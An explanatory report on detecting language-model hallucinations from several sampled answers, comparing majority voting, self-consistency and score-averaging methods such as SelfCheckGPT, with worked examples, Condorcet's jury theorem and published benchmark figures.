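# Majority Voting and Score Averaging for Detecting Hallucinations from Several Sampled Answers

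## How repeated sampling gives a signal of hallucination

In this report, a hallucination is a fluent answer from a large language model that is factually wrong or unsupported. One family of detectors asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, without comparing them to a reference work. Each randomly drawn answer is called a sample, and disagreement among the samples is evidence that the model is making the answer up. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied this idea to passages of biography. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied it to short factual answers, and *The Detectability Gap* (2026) still describes it as a common basis for detectors. It is appealing partly because it can work from text alone, which suits commercial models whose internal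 probabilities the user cannot see.

The methods differ mainly in their aggregation rule, the function that turns several samples or their scores into one detection score. The two simple rules are counting votes and averaging scores. Grouping the answers by meaning takes more work, and whether it helps enough to justify that work depends on the questions and answers.

### Why the answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The software can then draw the next token at random according to those probabilities (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*). The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different draw early on can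 change the rest of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T), where z is the list of logits.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature T = 1. The first token's probability rises to about 0.84 at T = 0.5 and above 0.999 at T = 0.1, and it falls to about 0.60 at T = 2. The first token stays more likely at every temperature. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about whole models. Temperature sharpens or flattens the differences in probability between a model's outputs, but it cannot move low-ranked outputs up the ranking. Temperature also has a practical upper limit, since several models in the same paper, including the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, already gave fewer valid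 outputs at T = 1.5.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time. In practice the answers often differ, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest cause. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. Detectors deliberately sample at a temperature above zero instead of relying on this variation.

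Most of them also need a main answer, which the user sees and the detector checks. Manakul and colleagues generated it at temperature 0 and then drew 20 samples at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues used 0.1 for the main answer and drew ten samples at 1. Some models don't allow a lower temperature for the main answer, so it is a random sample like the others. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that the service rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1.

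Variation between sampled answers is a useful signal of hallucination only if models vary more on what they don't know than on what they know. Manakul and colleagues explain why they should. Lionel Messi probably appears many times in a model's training text, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the token "footballer" gets most of the probability, and repeated samples agree. After "John Smith is a" the probability is spread over many professions, so each sample will look plausible but will probably differ from the one before.

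In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model has little basis for answering correctly when a birthday was rare in its training text. If a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of them wrong after this initial training. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not fix this because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

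Farquhar and colleagues use a narrower term, confabulation, for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Repeated sampling tests for arbitrariness, so it catches errors only to the extent that they vary between samples.

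Disagreement between samples doesn't always indicate hallucination, because the question may be vague or have several good answers. Samples may also agree on something false. *The Detectability Gap* separates "Ghost" hallucinations, which repeat the same wrong answer, from "Flickering" ones, which change between samples. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared the scores of several detection techniques across 16 models and found that they tracked an answer's consistency more closely than its correctness. This is expected of a method with no outside source of facts.

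### Four steps from samples to a warning

Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and that ten samples come back as follows.

| Wording of the sample | Times drawn | City named |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "Canberra, Australia" | 2 | Canberra |
| "It is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 3 | Sydney |

Every method discussed here turns such a set into a warning, or the absence of one, by the same procedure:

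1. Draw several samples for the same question. Each one costs a full run of the model, and Xia and colleagues note that these runs make up most of the expense.
2. Compare the samples, either with one another or with the main answer.
3. Aggregate the comparisons into a single score.
4. Apply a threshold. If the score falls on the wrong side, flag the answer.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, write the last step as a formula. Their detector gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1 and predicts a hallucination whenever the confidence is below a threshold. A warning score reverses this scale, so suspect answers get high values. Whoever runs the system decides what happens to a flagged answer. The software can replace it with "I do not know", send it to a human reviewer or look the matter up.

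The result of the vote depends heavily on how the second step compares answers. If answers are compared by exact wording, the table contains five different answers, with "Canberra" and "Sydney" tied at three samples each. If they are compared by meaning, it contains two, and Canberra leads by seven to three. The only difference is the equivalence test, the procedure that decides whether two answers mean the same.

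A short list of rules would be enough to test whether answers are equivalent if they were only a handful of city names. Free-form answers need a more general test, usually an entailment model, which is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. They require implication in both directions because a detailed statement implies a vaguer one without being equivalent to it. The model's input must also include the question, because "Paris" states nothing on its own but implies the full sentence when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

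The entailment model can be fairly small. One common choice is a version of DeBERTa, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, that has been further trained on labelled sentence pairs. A general-purpose model also works if it is prompted to reply with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds and chose GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters. Any mistakes the entailment model makes carry through to every later step.

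### Choosing an answer and detecting a bad one

Several samples can be used to choose an answer and to decide whether to trust it, and these two purposes are easy to confuse. To choose an answer, some systems show the user whichever one wins the most votes, as Xia and colleagues describe, while others show an extra answer generated at low temperature. In the Australian example, a vote by meaning serves both purposes, since it selects Canberra and gives a confidence of seven out of ten. But if ten samples named ten different cities, a vote with a tie-breaking rule would still pick one, and a detector should flag it.

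Detection scores come in two forms, which *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) writes as U(x) and U(x, y). U(x) scores the question x by how much the samples disagree among themselves, while U(x, y) scores a particular answer y by how much the samples disagree with it. Suppose seven of the ten samples are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney". Three samples conflict with a main answer of "Canberra" and seven with a main answer of "Sydney", so U(x, y) is more than twice as high for "Sydney". U(x) is the same in both cases because it is computed from the ten samples alone.

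Researchers still use both forms to predict whether the main answer is right. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, test both an exact match rate, which compares the original answer with each further sample, and semantic entropy, which pools the original with the other samples and treats them all equally. Low entropy for a question suggests that the main answer is right only if that answer belongs to the majority. A low temperature makes this likely but does not guarantee it.

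### How to tell whether a detector works

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers warning scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

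The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing aggregation rules that produce numbers on different scales. It does not show where to set the threshold in use, and a fairly high value does not prove that a detector has picked up uncertainty. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 scores on three small, older models and found that the link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. In one of their settings, the task was to stay faithful to a supplied text, and any claim that the text did not support counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. In that setting, answer length alone reached an AUROC of 0.75 with the largest of the three models, higher than all the uncertainty scores.

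Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers. If a well-calibrated detector reports 70% confidence for each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them should be right. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) stress in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that neither property implies the other. For example, halving every confidence that a well-calibrated detector reports makes the percentages far too low but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers stays the same. If a model is right 60% of the time, a detector that reports 60% for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

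*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence as the share of samples that fall into the most common meaning. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, this share matched the frequency of correct answers well when the model replied in a word or a sentence. Training a model to follow instructions disrupted this match, as did having it reason step by step before answering. Temperature also matters. Lamb and colleagues found that fixed conventional temperatures gave badly calibrated confidences, and that fitting a single temperature on a set of example questions improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. So if seven out of ten samples from a chat model at its default settings give Canberra, that share may be useful for ranking the answer's reliability against that of other answers without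 meaning that Canberra has a 70% chance of being right.

### The three aggregation rules

Majority voting calculates the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, called the vote share, and treats a low share as a warning. Score averaging gives each sample or pair of samples a number, such as the probability that the sample contradicts the main answer, and takes the mean. Clustering puts samples that have the same meaning, according to the equivalence test, into semantic clusters and then measures how the samples are spread across them. The usual measure is semantic entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of that distribution.

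## Majority voting: counting the answers that agree

Voting over samples became popular as a way to get better answers out of a model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it for questions that take several steps of reasoning, and they called the method self-consistency. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The procedure has three steps:

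1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples.
2. Draw many samples at a temperature above zero, each with its own reasoning and its own final answer.
3. Ignore the reasoning and choose the final answer that occurs most often.

If aᵢ is the final answer in sample i, the chosen answer is the value of a that maximises

votes(a) = Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

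In one test question, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between them. When Google's PaLM-540B always took the most probable token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled answer, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than mistaken ones do.

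Majority voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The older LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%. Gains were smaller on common-sense questions, with PaLM-540B rising from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. Newer models make fewer mistakes on easy problems, so voting has less to correct. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, drew ten samples per question and found that voting raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 95.9% to 96.9%. On the harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark, voting still raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71.9% to 76.7%.

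A plain vote gives every sample the same weight. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length. With PaLM-540B, this scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than the plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Agreement between samples was therefore a better sign of a correct answer than the probability of any one sample.

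### From a count to a warning score

Wang and colleagues noticed that on GSM8K the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. The simplest warning score based on this idea is

warning = 1 − vote share.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues include this score in their toolkit as LabelProb (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, 2024). They class it as a black-box method, meaning it needs only the text of the answers.

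The vote share does not reflect how the losing votes are distributed. If four answers each get a quarter of the samples, the vote share is 0.25, even though the "winner" is no more frequent than the other answers. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) therefore also measure the first-second distance, which is the vote share of the most frequent answer minus that of the runner-up. In the four-way tie, this distance is 0.

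For the ten samples about the capital of Australia, the two scores come out as follows.

| How the vote compares answers | Votes | Vote share | 1 − vote share | First-second distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| By meaning | 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A large distance means high confidence, so a detector has to subtract the distance from 1 to get a warning score. That score is 1, the highest possible warning, when answers are matched by wording, and 0.6 when they are matched by meaning.

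When all the samples fall on two answers, the distance is twice the vote share minus 1, so both scores rank questions in the same order. With three or more answers, the rankings can differ. Suppose ten samples split five to five on one question, while on another, one answer gets five votes and five other answers get one each. The vote share is 0.5 for both questions, but the distance is 0 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so only the distance indicates a higher risk for the even split. This seems sensible if a single strong rival is more worrying than scattered mistakes, as it often is in arithmetic. In Lyu and colleagues' calibration tests, neither score was better for every model.

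Both scores describe the answer that won the vote. If the user sees a separate main answer, the detector should count the samples that agree with that answer instead.

### Every vote contains an equivalence test

A program has to identify which answers are the same before it can count votes. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions because the program only compares letters. Numbers are nearly as easy, though someone has to decide whether "0.5", "1/2" and "50%" count as one answer. Wang and colleagues' program takes the first number after the words "The answer is", and Lyu and colleagues extract answers with a similar pattern-matching rule.

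Two computer programs can look different and still do the same job, so a common way to check whether they agree is to run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, compared a strict version of this test, which requires identical results, with a looser one that allows small differences. On a set of data-science tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 26.0% with a single low-temperature answer, 29.8% with the strict vote and 30.3% with the looser one.

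Exact matching doesn't work for free text. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Integrative Decoding* that this is why earlier work on voting mostly stayed with arithmetic and multiple choice, where it does work. A detector can instead ask for yes-or-no verdicts on the main answer and count them, but then it no longer compares the samples' wording directly.

A poor equivalence test harms detection more than it harms the choice of an answer. Suppose six of the seven Canberra samples had the same wording and the seventh differed. Exact matching would still choose Canberra, now with a vote share of 0.6 instead of 0.7. If the seven samples had four different wordings, with four votes for the most common, Canberra would still beat Sydney by four to three, but its share would drop to 0.4. The choice is right in both cases, but in the second, differences in phrasing alone double the warning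 score from 0.3 to 0.6.

### Voting on free text

One way to extend majority voting is to have a language model compare the answers. In universal self-consistency, Chen and colleagues put all the samples into one prompt and ask the model which response is most consistent with the rest. The version of this prompt in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) ends with the instruction "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus". One of its examples is a word problem about a girl who keeps rewriting the alphabet, where some responses answer 130 letters and others 117.

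The method can also compare answers that only partly agree. Chen and colleagues describe a question whose answer is a list of names. No two samples gave the same list, so a strict vote would have been a tie, with one vote for each list. The model instead picked the list whose names appeared most often in the other samples.

On problems where ordinary voting is possible, it and universal self-consistency gave similar results. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, ordinary voting reached 90.4% on GSM8K and universal self-consistency reached 90.2%. Ordinary voting does not work on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the answers are free text. Compared with a single answer at temperature 0, universal self-consistency raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5.

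But when Chen and colleagues went from 8 samples to 16, the model's choice matched the true vote less often, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell. They suggest that the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting may be the cause. Cheng and colleagues later tested the method on six other models. On TruthfulQA, it made answers more truthful for five of them, by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, but less truthful for Llama 2, by 4.4 points. On document-length answers, the proportion of true statements fell slightly for all six.

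Universal self-consistency is also awkward to use as a detector. It returns the index of the chosen response but not how many others agree with it, so there is no vote share on which to base a warning. A user could ask the model for the count, but the model seems to be weak at counting.

Oh and Lee's method, Latent Self-Consistency, instead compares the model's internal representations of the answers. It adds six special tokens after each finished sample, runs the model over them, and averages the resulting internal states into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole answer. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. The method then scores each sample by its average similarity to the others, using an exponential function to give close matches extra weight, and picks the sample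 with the highest score.

Oh and Lee train only the six added tokens and leave the model unchanged. They use examples in which a program has already identified which samples reach the same answer. Training pulls the embeddings of matching answers together and pushes the others apart, which in effect teaches the six tokens to test whether answers are equivalent.

Oh and Lee compared the methods on three models, with ten samples per question. The accuracy figures below are averages over six short-answer benchmarks. Oh and Lee also measured how often each method chose an answer from the largest group of matching answers. Those figures are averages over four short-answer and three long-answer benchmarks. For the long answers, GPT-4.1 identified the largest group.

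| Model | Accuracy, exact-match vote | Accuracy, universal self-consistency | Accuracy, Latent Self-Consistency | Choice in the majority, universal | Choice in the majority, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 67.7% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 84.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 90.1% | 97.3% |

Latent Self-Consistency finds the majority far more reliably, and it added at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for universal self-consistency. On short answers, however, it is no more accurate than an exact-match vote. Even on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions where wording can vary, it beat exact matching with one model, lost narrowly with another and tied with the third. A plain count is therefore hard to improve on for choosing among short answers.

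Unlike universal self-consistency, the latent method produces a number that could serve as a warning score, but on MATH the average gap between this number and the actual accuracy was 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the plain vote share. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which rules out commercial models that return only text. Because it averages similarities, it is not strictly a vote, though it is meant to find the majority.

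### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group that votes on two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows, and it approaches 1. If p is below one half, that chance falls towards 0. (An odd number of voters avoids ties.)

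With 11 voters, a majority needs at least six votes, so the chance that it is right is

P = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 11. At p = 0.6 the result is about 0.75, and at p = 0.4 it is about 0.25. With 101 voters the two figures become about 0.98 and 0.02. The same rule that corrects the errors of fairly good voters therefore multiplies those of fairly bad ones.

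Samples from one model satisfy the independence condition in a narrow sense, because the model generates each one separately from the same question. But they all come from the same probability distribution, so a misconception that the model picked up in training affects every sample, whereas jurors with separate evidence can make up for one another's mistakes. Extra samples only give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) describes self-consistency as a way to estimate the model's distribution over answers and select the most probable one.

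Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with probability 0.55 and "Canberra" with probability 0.45. A majority vote over 11 samples chooses Canberra about 37% of the time. With 1,001 samples, it chooses Canberra less than 0.1% of the time. Adding samples makes the vote converge on the model's most likely answer, which in this case is wrong. Adding votes from different models can help only if those models don't make the same mistake.

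Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, try to change the model's distribution of answers instead of drawing more samples from it. Whenever a new sample disagrees with the current majority, their system asks the model to explain the discrepancy and adds the resulting advice to later prompts, so the samples are no longer independent. With GPT-3.5, the method scored 86.7% on GSM8K using 19 calls to the model, compared with 85.4% for an ordinary vote using 20. With Llama 3 70B, it did slightly worse than the ordinary vote on SVAMP, another set of maths problems.

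### Why average accuracy is not enough

The probability p also varies from question to question, so a model's average accuracy is not enough to predict whether voting will help. For example, a model might average 60% accuracy on two-option questions. If p is 0.6 on every question, a majority vote over 11 answers raises accuracy to about 75%. But the average is also 60% if p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Voting then yields the right answer on nearly all of the easier half but only about 8% of the harder half, and overall accuracy drops to about 54%.

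Detection can work well in that second case even though voting makes the answers worse. On the easier questions the right answer wins with a true share of 0.9, and on the harder ones the wrong answer usually wins with a true share of 0.7. Given enough samples, a threshold of 0.8 would separate the two groups almost perfectly. But if p were 0.05 on the harder questions, the wrong answers would win with a share of 0.95 and would look safer than the right ones. A detector based on vote share can therefore work even when the majority is wrong, as long as wrong majorities are smaller than right ones.

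### More than two possible answers

With many possible answers, the winner needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each. With enough samples, the right answer wins almost every time, although a probability of 0.4 would lead to failure in a two-option vote. The right answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong answer. By the same logic, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.3 can win if the right one has only 0.25.

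This probably explains why voting helped even weak models in Wang and colleagues' tests. Voting raised LaMDA-137B's accuracy on GSM8K by more than ten percentage points, from 17.1% with a single answer. Wrong answers to a maths problem can be almost any number, so they rarely get many votes. Voting barely changed the accuracy of the small model UL2-20B on a task with only two possible answers, which was to track whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. The model scored 50.4% with one answer and 50.5% with a vote.

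The number of possible answers also changes what a vote share means. On a yes-or-no question, the winning answer's share can't fall below 0.5, and ten tosses of a fair coin split at least six to four about three times in four, so a share of 0.6 is very weak evidence. On a maths problem with hundreds of conceivable answers, six samples out of ten would hardly ever agree by chance. A single threshold would therefore be too lenient for yes-or-no questions or too strict for maths problems.

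### How precise a vote share is

A vote share from a handful of samples is only an estimate of the probability that the model gives the answer. For an answer with a true share p, the standard error of an estimate from n samples is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the standard error is about 0.15, so observed shares of 0.5 and 0.7 are both ordinary results for the same question. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so forty samples bring it down to about 0.08.

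The effect on a detector that uses a threshold can be large. Suppose the detector flags every answer with a vote share below 0.7. It should flag an answer whose true share is 0.6 but not one whose true share is 0.8. The table shows how often it would flag each.

| Samples | Flagged when the true share is 0.6 | Flagged when the true share is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 12% |
| 40 | 87% | 4% |

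With ten samples, the detector misses more than a third of the answers it should flag, even though both true shares are 0.1 away from the threshold. Complete agreement is not conclusive either, since an answer with a true share of 0.8 gets all ten votes about 11% of the time.

The winning answer's share of the votes is also biased upward. The formula assumes that the answer is chosen in advance, but a vote picks whichever answer is ahead. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the winner of ten votes has an average share of about 0.62, not 0.5. Small samples therefore make a model's answers look more consistent than they are, especially when the leading answers are close.

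These errors matter less for choosing an answer, because the vote only has to identify the most common one. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which gave most of the gain in most cases. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10 to 20, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 85.2% to 85.4%. A detector depends on the size of the most common answer's lead, so it can still benefit from more samples after the chosen answer has stopped changing. The threshold should also be set using examples with the same temperature and number of samples as the detector will use, since changing either changes the distribution of vote shares.

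## Averaging: taking the mean of scores over samples

A vote reduces each comparison between answers to a match or a mismatch. Many comparison methods produce a graded score, such as a probability of 0.6 that a sample contradicts the main answer, and averaging keeps that detail. Detectors that average use the arithmetic mean, but they differ in what they average. In the table, r is the main answer, sₙ is the nth of N samples, and P(sₙ) is the probability the model gave that sample. The inconsistency d, the similarity w and the judge's score j all run from 0 to 1.

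| What the detector averages | Warning score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency of the main answer with each sample | (1/N) Σₙ d(r, sₙ) | Text of the main answer and samples |
| Dissimilarity of all pairs of samples | 1 − (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ w(sᵢ, sⱼ) | Text of the samples |
| Negative log-probability of each sample | −(1/N) Σₙ log P(sₙ) | Token probabilities |
| Repeated scores from a judging model for one fixed answer | 1 − (1/K) Σₖ jₖ | Text of one answer and K runs of the judge |

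The inconsistency score and the judge's score apply to one answer, while the pairwise score and the log-probability score apply to the question as a whole.

### Comparing the main answer with each sample

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, checks a long answer one sentence at a time:

1. Generate the main answer and split it into sentences.
2. Draw N more answers to the same prompt.
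3. Compare each sentence of the main answer with each whole sample, which gives an inconsistency score.
4. Average a sentence's scores over the N samples. A result near 0 suggests that the sentence is true, and a result near 1 suggests a hallucination.
5. To score the whole passage, average again over its sentences.

The method has five variants, which differ mainly in how they make the comparison.

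**BERTScore** measures how similar two sentences are by comparing numerical representations of their words. The detector finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the result from 1.

**Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A separate model answers each question after reading the main answer, and again after reading each sample. The basic score is the fraction of samples that lead to a different choice, averaged over the questions.

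The **n-gram** variant pools the samples instead of scoring them one by one. It counts how often each word, or short run of words, appears in the samples and the main answer, and converts the counts into probabilities. A sentence's warning score is either the average or the highest negative log-probability of its words, and it has no upper limit.

**NLI** uses an entailment model. If z_c and z_e are the model's logits for contradiction and entailment, the score for one sample is

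P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).

This formula leaves out the neutral class. When a sample doesn't mention the matter, both logits may be low, and the score then depends on the small difference between them.

The **prompt** variant uses a language model prompt to check whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With twelve "No" verdicts, seven "Yes" and one unclear reply, the score is (12 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.625. This mean is essentially the share of "No" verdicts, so the prompt variant is close to a vote. It differs from a test for contradiction when a sample omits a detail in the sentence, because the sample then neither supports nor contradicts that detail.

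### The experiment on GPT-3 biographies

Manakul and colleagues tested all five variants on text from GPT-3, then a leading model. They picked 238 subjects at random from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, so that none would be very obscure. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each, for a total of 1,908 sentences. Human annotators labelled 39.9% of the sentences as majorly inaccurate, 33.1% as having minor inaccuracies and 27.0% as accurate. The detector compared each sentence with 20 samples.

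The measure for single sentences was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the fraction of flagged sentences that are false, recall is the fraction of false sentences that the detector flags, and the area summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random flagging scores 73.0% because that is the share of sentences that contain an error. For whole passages, the measure was the correlation between the detector's score and the annotators' score.

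| Method | Area for finding false sentences | Area for finding true sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, averaged | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0% | 44.2% | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3% | 48.1% | 0.61 |
| Single words, rarest word | 85.6% | 58.5% | 0.65 |
| NLI | 92.5% | 66.1% | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 93.4% | 67.1% | 0.78 |

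The two variants that test whether a sample supports or contradicts a sentence did much better than those that compare wording. But the high percentages in the first column are partly due to how often GPT-3 was wrong. A harder task was to find the majorly inaccurate sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. On this task, the prompt variant reached 53.2%, compared with 29.7% for random scores, while NLI fell to 45.2%, slightly below BERTScore at 46.0%.

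In the single-word variant, scoring each sentence by its rarest word gave a passage correlation of 0.65, but averaging over all the words gave only 0.41. If a 20-word sentence contains one invented year, the other 19 words can look normal and hide the error in the average. Averaging over a passage can hide a single false sentence in the same way, which is one reason to score smaller claims separately.

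More samples improved the results, with diminishing returns. In the prompt variant with ChatGPT as the judge, the passage correlation rose from 0.765 with 4 samples to 0.783 with 20. The n-gram variant needed the most samples before its results levelled off. The prompt variant's main drawback was its cost. Checking 1,908 sentences against 20 samples each required 38,160 verdicts, which cost about $20 with ChatGPT or $200 with GPT-3 at the prices of the time. Manakul and colleagues therefore considered NLI perhaps the most practical choice.

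These figures describe an old model and one kind of text. More recently, *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used SelfCheckGPT as a baseline on four question-answering datasets. SelfCheckGPT's average AUROC was 0.67 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, so it still detected errors for newer models, though far from perfectly.

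### Averaging over all pairs of samples

A detector can also leave out the main answer and compare the samples with one another. The oldest version of this idea, mean lexical similarity, came from machine translation. It compares every pair of samples by their shared words and takes the average:

mean similarity = (2 / (N(N − 1))) Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ).

A common choice for sim is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Subtracting the mean from 1 gives a warning score.

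Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, proposed a related measure called the degree-matrix score. It starts with a table of similarities wᵢⱼ between samples i and j. An entailment model can give a different probability in each direction, so the detector averages the two. The sum of row j, written Dⱼ, is the degree of sample j and is high when that sample resembles many others. This gives a score for the question and a score for each sample:

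U = 1 − (1/N²) Σⱼ Dⱼ  and  C(sⱼ) = Dⱼ / N.

U is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, and C is the confidence in one answer. Suppose the similarity is 1 when two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise. For the seven Canberra and three Sydney samples, the row sums are 7 for each Canberra answer and 3 for each Sydney answer. The total is 7 × 7 + 3 × 3 = 58, so U is 1 − 58/100 = 0.42, and C is 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney. With these 0-or-1 similarities, C equals the vote share, and U equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares.

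The result changes when the similarity measure changes. Lin and colleagues tested Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. The same ten samples then give these scores:

| Similarity measure | U for the ten samples |
|---|---|
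| Identical wording | 0.76 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.64 |
| Same meaning | 0.42 |

Jaccard similarity gives the differently worded Canberra answers partial credit, which brings the score closer to the one based on meaning. However, it ignores word order, can miss a "not", and can give conflicting answers a high similarity score because they share words.

An entailment model avoids some of these problems, but the detector still has to measure either entailment or the absence of contradiction. Lin and colleagues generally got better results with entailment. One of their questions was why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and the ten answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Most of the answers were poor, but few contradicted one another, so a score based on contradiction indicated low uncertainty. A score based on entailment correctly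 indicated high uncertainty, because few of the answers implied one another.

C usually predicted better than U whether an individual answer was right, as expected, since C can give each sample a different score. Even three samples gave useful scores in Lin and colleagues' tests.

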